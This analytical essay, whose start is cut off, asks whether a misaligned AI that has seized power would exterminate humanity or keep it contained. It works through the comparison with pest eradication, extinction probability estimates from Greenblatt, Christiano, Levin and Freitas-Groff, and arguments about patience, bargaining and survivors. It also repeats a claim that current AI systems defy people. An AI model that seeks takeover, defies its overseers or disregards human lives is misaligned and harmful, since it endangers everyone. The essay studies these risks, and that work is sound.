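| Industrial growth by the AIs | About a 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| AIs that actively want to kill people | About an 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, including killing to keep power | About 25% of people on average, if industrial growth does not cause extinction | 5% |

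The first row follows from his estimate that sparing people would delay AIs by probably less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. He thinks there is an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, which he rounds to a 70% chance that people survive industrial growth for this reason. He then adjusts the result slightly because some AIs might care more than a little.

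An AI might keep people alive because of its own values, but Greenblatt also considers the possibility that others, such as aliens it meets later, would reward it for doing so. One reader who accepted the structure of his argument put the chance that an AI would have any motivation to keep people alive at no more than 10% to 15%. If that estimate replaced Greenblatt's, his argument would imply that industrial growth would probably end humanity.

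The argument from pest control belongs in the last row of the table, which adds about five percentage points to Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of extinction. That row includes other reasons besides killing people because they threaten the AI's hold on power. Deliberate eradication of a threat is therefore a small part of the extinction risk he estimates, and most of it comes from AIs pursuing something else.

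Levin, responding to Greenblatt, expects a misaligned AI to kill either few people or nearly everyone. People would fight back if they saw their habitat being destroyed, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Levin also argues that societies limit the damage from a disaster until their defences fail, after which losses rise very fast. Airliner accidents follow a similar pattern. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

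| Who | Judgment | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leadership | Over 90% chance of extinction | No aggressive policy response soon |
| Christiano | About a 50% chance of billions of deaths | AI takeover |
| Greenblatt | About 50% of people die on average; 25% chance of extinction | AI takeover |
| Levin | 29% chance that all or nearly all people die, 8% that between 1% and 99% do, 63% that fewer than 1% do | Includes futures without a takeover |

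Levin converts the last row into about 89% expected deaths given takeover. That figure appears to count only the 37% of cases in which AI kills more than 1% of people. If half the population dies on average in the middle group, the expected share is (29 + 4)/37, or 89%. This calculation would leave out a takeover that killed almost nobody, which Greenblatt includes, so the two estimates differ less than they appear to. Levin's 29% also doesn't separate extermination from containment, because it combines extinction with a future in which a tiny number of people survive in zoo-like conditions.

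All these numbers are personal judgments. There are no past AI takeovers to check them against, and agreement between two people who have read the same essays is little evidence that they are right.

### Does patience favour killing?

With pests, a low discount rate favours eradication. The AI that Soares imagines is extremely patient. He suggests it would value a small increase in speed because it could then reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range. For an AI that patient, even a small annual saving from no longer having to contain humans could justify a large effort to exterminate them now.

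Patience also makes a permanent failure of containment worse for the AI. Malaria programmes can usually recover from a lapse, but an AI that lost power to a rival might never regain it. A patient AI would then lose most of the value of its plans. The comparison with pests supports the case for extermination most clearly on this point.

Participants in one online discussion disagreed about whether containment could last. One doubted that an AI could stop people from building a rival throughout the next 10^36 years, a rough figure for how long life might continue in the universe, because somebody would eventually work out how and find a place to hide the work. Another replied that an AI with vastly greater resources could guard every person using a negligible share of them, and would easily defeat anything people managed to build.

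The mathematics of lapses does not decide between them. With a constant risk of failure each year, containment will almost certainly fail eventually. But the chance of ever having a lapse cannot be greater than the sum of the yearly risks:

h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …

If the risk halved every year, this sum would stay below twice the first year's risk, however long containment lasted. An AI that kept improving while people stayed within fixed limits might achieve such a decline. The human programmes in this record did not, because they depended on budgets, elections and officials' attention.

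Greenblatt and Christiano both mention a high discount rate, meaning impatience, as a reason an AI might let people die, since sparing them would delay its industrial growth at the start. A month's delay hardly matters to an AI that plans for billions of years, but it could matter a great deal to one that wants results now. A low discount rate therefore weakens the case for letting people die to save time, even though it strengthens the case for killing them to remove a lasting threat.

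Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI is less likely to attempt a takeover, because much of what it wanted might have lost its value by the time it won, and because it would have more reason to accept a deal with people.

A patient AI could also postpone the decision. Control leaves eradication possible later, as it does with pests, whereas extinction is irreversible. If the AI expected to become more capable, a later attempt would be safer. It would also have more time to learn whether people were useful to it. Waiting would be unattractive only if people could become more dangerous in the meantime.

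### Power, threat and the cost of failure

The first and fourth premises are hard to satisfy together. An AI with effectively all power could be confident of success, but would have little to fear from the people it was thinking of killing. If people could still defeat it, the AI would have more to fear from them, but also more to lose from a failed attempt, which could alert them to the danger while they were still able to respond. The malaria campaign's failure led to a loss of expertise and donors' support, whereas an AI that failed could lose everything.

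Christiano thinks deliberate killing is most plausible for weaker AIs and for AIs at war with one another. He estimates that a powerful AI civilisation could reduce the chance of being seriously inconvenienced by humanity to far below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. A weaker AI might not be able to make people harmless without killing them. An AI fighting an equal might need resources quickly, because being a few days faster could decide the war.

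Soares thinks a single system could quickly gain a decisive advantage, so he does not expect a long fight between AIs, and that motive would be short-lived. If he is right, people would be a serious threat to the AI only briefly. That weakens one reason for deliberate killing, but it would not protect people from an AI that simply wants their resources.

The dilemma about power has a good reply. As an AI becomes stronger, people threaten it less, but killing them also takes less effort. One participant in the discussion about containment argued that an AI would have reason to kill people as long as the threat they posed outweighed the effort of killing them, even if both were tiny. The same participant found the size of the threat confusing to estimate, and nobody has shown whether the threat or the effort would shrink faster.

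Guarding people might also take fewer resources than it first appears. Another commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that an AI society would already have its own security, so protecting itself from humans would mean extending that system. By the same reasoning, killing everyone would save less than the second premise suggests, because the AI would still have to watch for faults in its own copies and for rival AIs that already existed. In the break-even formula, the eradication dividend includes only spending that would stop if humanity were gone.

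The stored smallpox virus is the closest parallel in which people have had to choose between containing a dangerous organism and destroying it. They have put off destroying it because it may still be useful and waiting has few drawbacks. An AI might keep humans alive for similar reasons. But humans, unlike the virus, could plan an escape, and the virus became easy to guard only after it had stopped infecting anyone.

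### Survivors in remote places

Killing nearly every member of a population is much easier than killing all of them, as the failure on Henderson Island showed. Humans are far more widely dispersed than any population that managers have eradicated, and they would try to hide. Vermeer (2025), who led a study of the question at the US research organisation RAND, concluded in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that people are so adaptable, numerous and dispersed that an AI would find it very hard, though not impossible, to drive them extinct.

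This counts against extinction, but it may matter little to the AI's decision. A few scattered survivors would be unable to build a superintelligence. Humans also reproduce slowly, and the survivors' descendants would need to rebuild an industrial economy before they became dangerous again. An AI concerned only about rivals could therefore stop long before killing the last person. In disease-control terms, it would have achieved control, with an appalling number of deaths, and would have little reason to pursue eradication.

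If an AI did aim for extinction, it would not have to guard against reinvasion, as most pest managers do, because the Earth's human population is closed, like the rats on an island that no ship visits. It would still have to prove that nobody was left. Finding nobody in a search is weak evidence about places the searchers cannot reach, and human survivors would deliberately hide in such places.

Past campaigns are a weak guide to how well a superintelligence could exterminate or contain humanity. Health agencies and conservation charities had little money and limited tools, and they often failed because of poor information or politics. Better methods have repeatedly expanded what was possible, as helicopters did on large islands, and an AI's abilities might far exceed those of any human campaign. Past campaigns help explain why the last survivors are hard to reach, but they give no basis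 for estimating the probability that an AI would fail.

### How people differ from pests

Rabbits evolved resistance to myxoma virus over several generations without knowing what was killing them, whereas people can foresee a threat and organise against it before it arrives. This makes any attempt against people harder, but it also makes them more threatening than any pest, so it strengthens the first premise and weakens the fourth. This foresight is also why Levin expects few intermediate outcomes.

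People can also bargain. Both sides usually lose something in a war, so there is often a settlement that each would prefer. An AI would give up no more in a settlement than it would lose in a conflict, and for a very powerful AI this might be too little to support everyone. The agreement would also have to last. If the AI's power was still growing, it would lose less by fighting each year, and people would have little reason to trust a promise it made when it was weaker. A settlement is therefore most credible early, before either side can impose its wishes.

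Some species survive because they are useful to people. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of bees, which can be a nuisance. People could eradicate them if they thought it worth the effort, but protect them because they pollinate crops. Soares's counterexample is the horse, whose numbers fell dramatically once machines could do its work. Similarly, people would be useful to an AI only until it found a more efficient substitute, which might not take a superintelligence long.

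The remaining horses survive largely because people like having them around. Being valued protects a species more reliably than being useful, because the protection doesn't depend on the price of an alternative. Henderson's flightless rails didn't help kill rats, but the team kept some of them safe in captivity because it cared whether the species survived. An AI that cared even slightly about human survival might take similar precautions during its own projects.

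There might also be several AIs with different goals. Just as one country can block the eradication of a disease, a single AI that sheltered some people could prevent human extinction if the others could not or would not overrule it. But a single AI that expanded its industry without restraint could ruin the Earth for everyone unless the others stopped it. Having many AIs therefore makes coordinated extermination less likely but increases the danger from carelessness and from war between them.

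The comparison also assumes that the decision-maker calculates which option is better. Human officials often did not, as when Zanzibar decided to end malaria spraying. Levin argues that today's AI systems tend to defy people when their behaviour has become erratic, and that a future system could act destructively even if this severely set back its own goals. Greenblatt mentions a less dramatic failure, in which an AI has a slight wish to keep people alive but never gets round to acting on it. Large human organisations regularly neglect minor priorities in this way, even when meeting them would take few resources.

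### Extinction as a by-product

People have driven many species to extinction, but they seldom set out to do so. They hunted animals for food, cleared forests for farmland and carried rats to islands in their ships. Deliberate extermination contributed to a few extinctions. Tasmania's government paid bounties for the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator that farmers blamed for killing sheep, and the last known one died in 1936.

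People can drive a species extinct by taking its habitat, without ever weighing eradication against control. If an AI treated humanity this way, people would die even if all four premises were false. Humanity's survival would depend on how much of the Earth the AI used and whether it cared enough to leave people a place to live.

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) uses the effects of humans and invasive species on other animals to estimate the danger from AI. In this method, called reference-class forecasting, a forecaster counts how often similar past events had a given result and uses that frequency as a starting estimate. The frequency varies enormously depending on which events are chosen for comparison.

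| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Genera of large animals lost soon after humans arrived | 67% |
| Species of large animals lost soon after humans arrived | 50% |
| The same 50%, divided among the eight great ape species | 6% |
| The same 50%, divided among 450 primate species | 0.1% |
| Rise in a bird species' risk of extinction for each predatory mammal introduced | 0.6 percentage points |

The third and fourth rows are adjusted because other intelligent animals have not caused waves of extinction. Chimpanzees, for instance, are much cleverer than mice but have not wiped them out. But if humans were so destructive because of an ability that chimpanzees lack and a superintelligence would have, the unadjusted 50% is the better comparison.

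Freitas-Groff combines these figures with other reference classes, such as past inventions and known extinction risks, and estimates an average chance of 0.03% to 4% that AI causes human extinction by 2070. The average share of humanity's present resources that AI would control is much higher, at 16% to 26%. The extinction estimate is not comparable with Greenblatt's 25%, because it does not assume that a takeover has happened. The gap between the extinction and resource estimates fits the history of other species, most of which have lost habitat to people without going extinct.

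Freitas-Groff did not count deliberate extinctions separately. He groups hunting, disease and competition as cases of a species using an ecosystem "without regard to neighboring species", and suggests that an AI might use resources with the same disregard for people. He calls the exercise rough and non-academic, with many subjective decisions about which cases to include and how to weight them. In a forum post about the work, *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, he says it led him to consider AI more important and extinction itself less likely than he had before, though his own estimates of both remained above the figures in the report.
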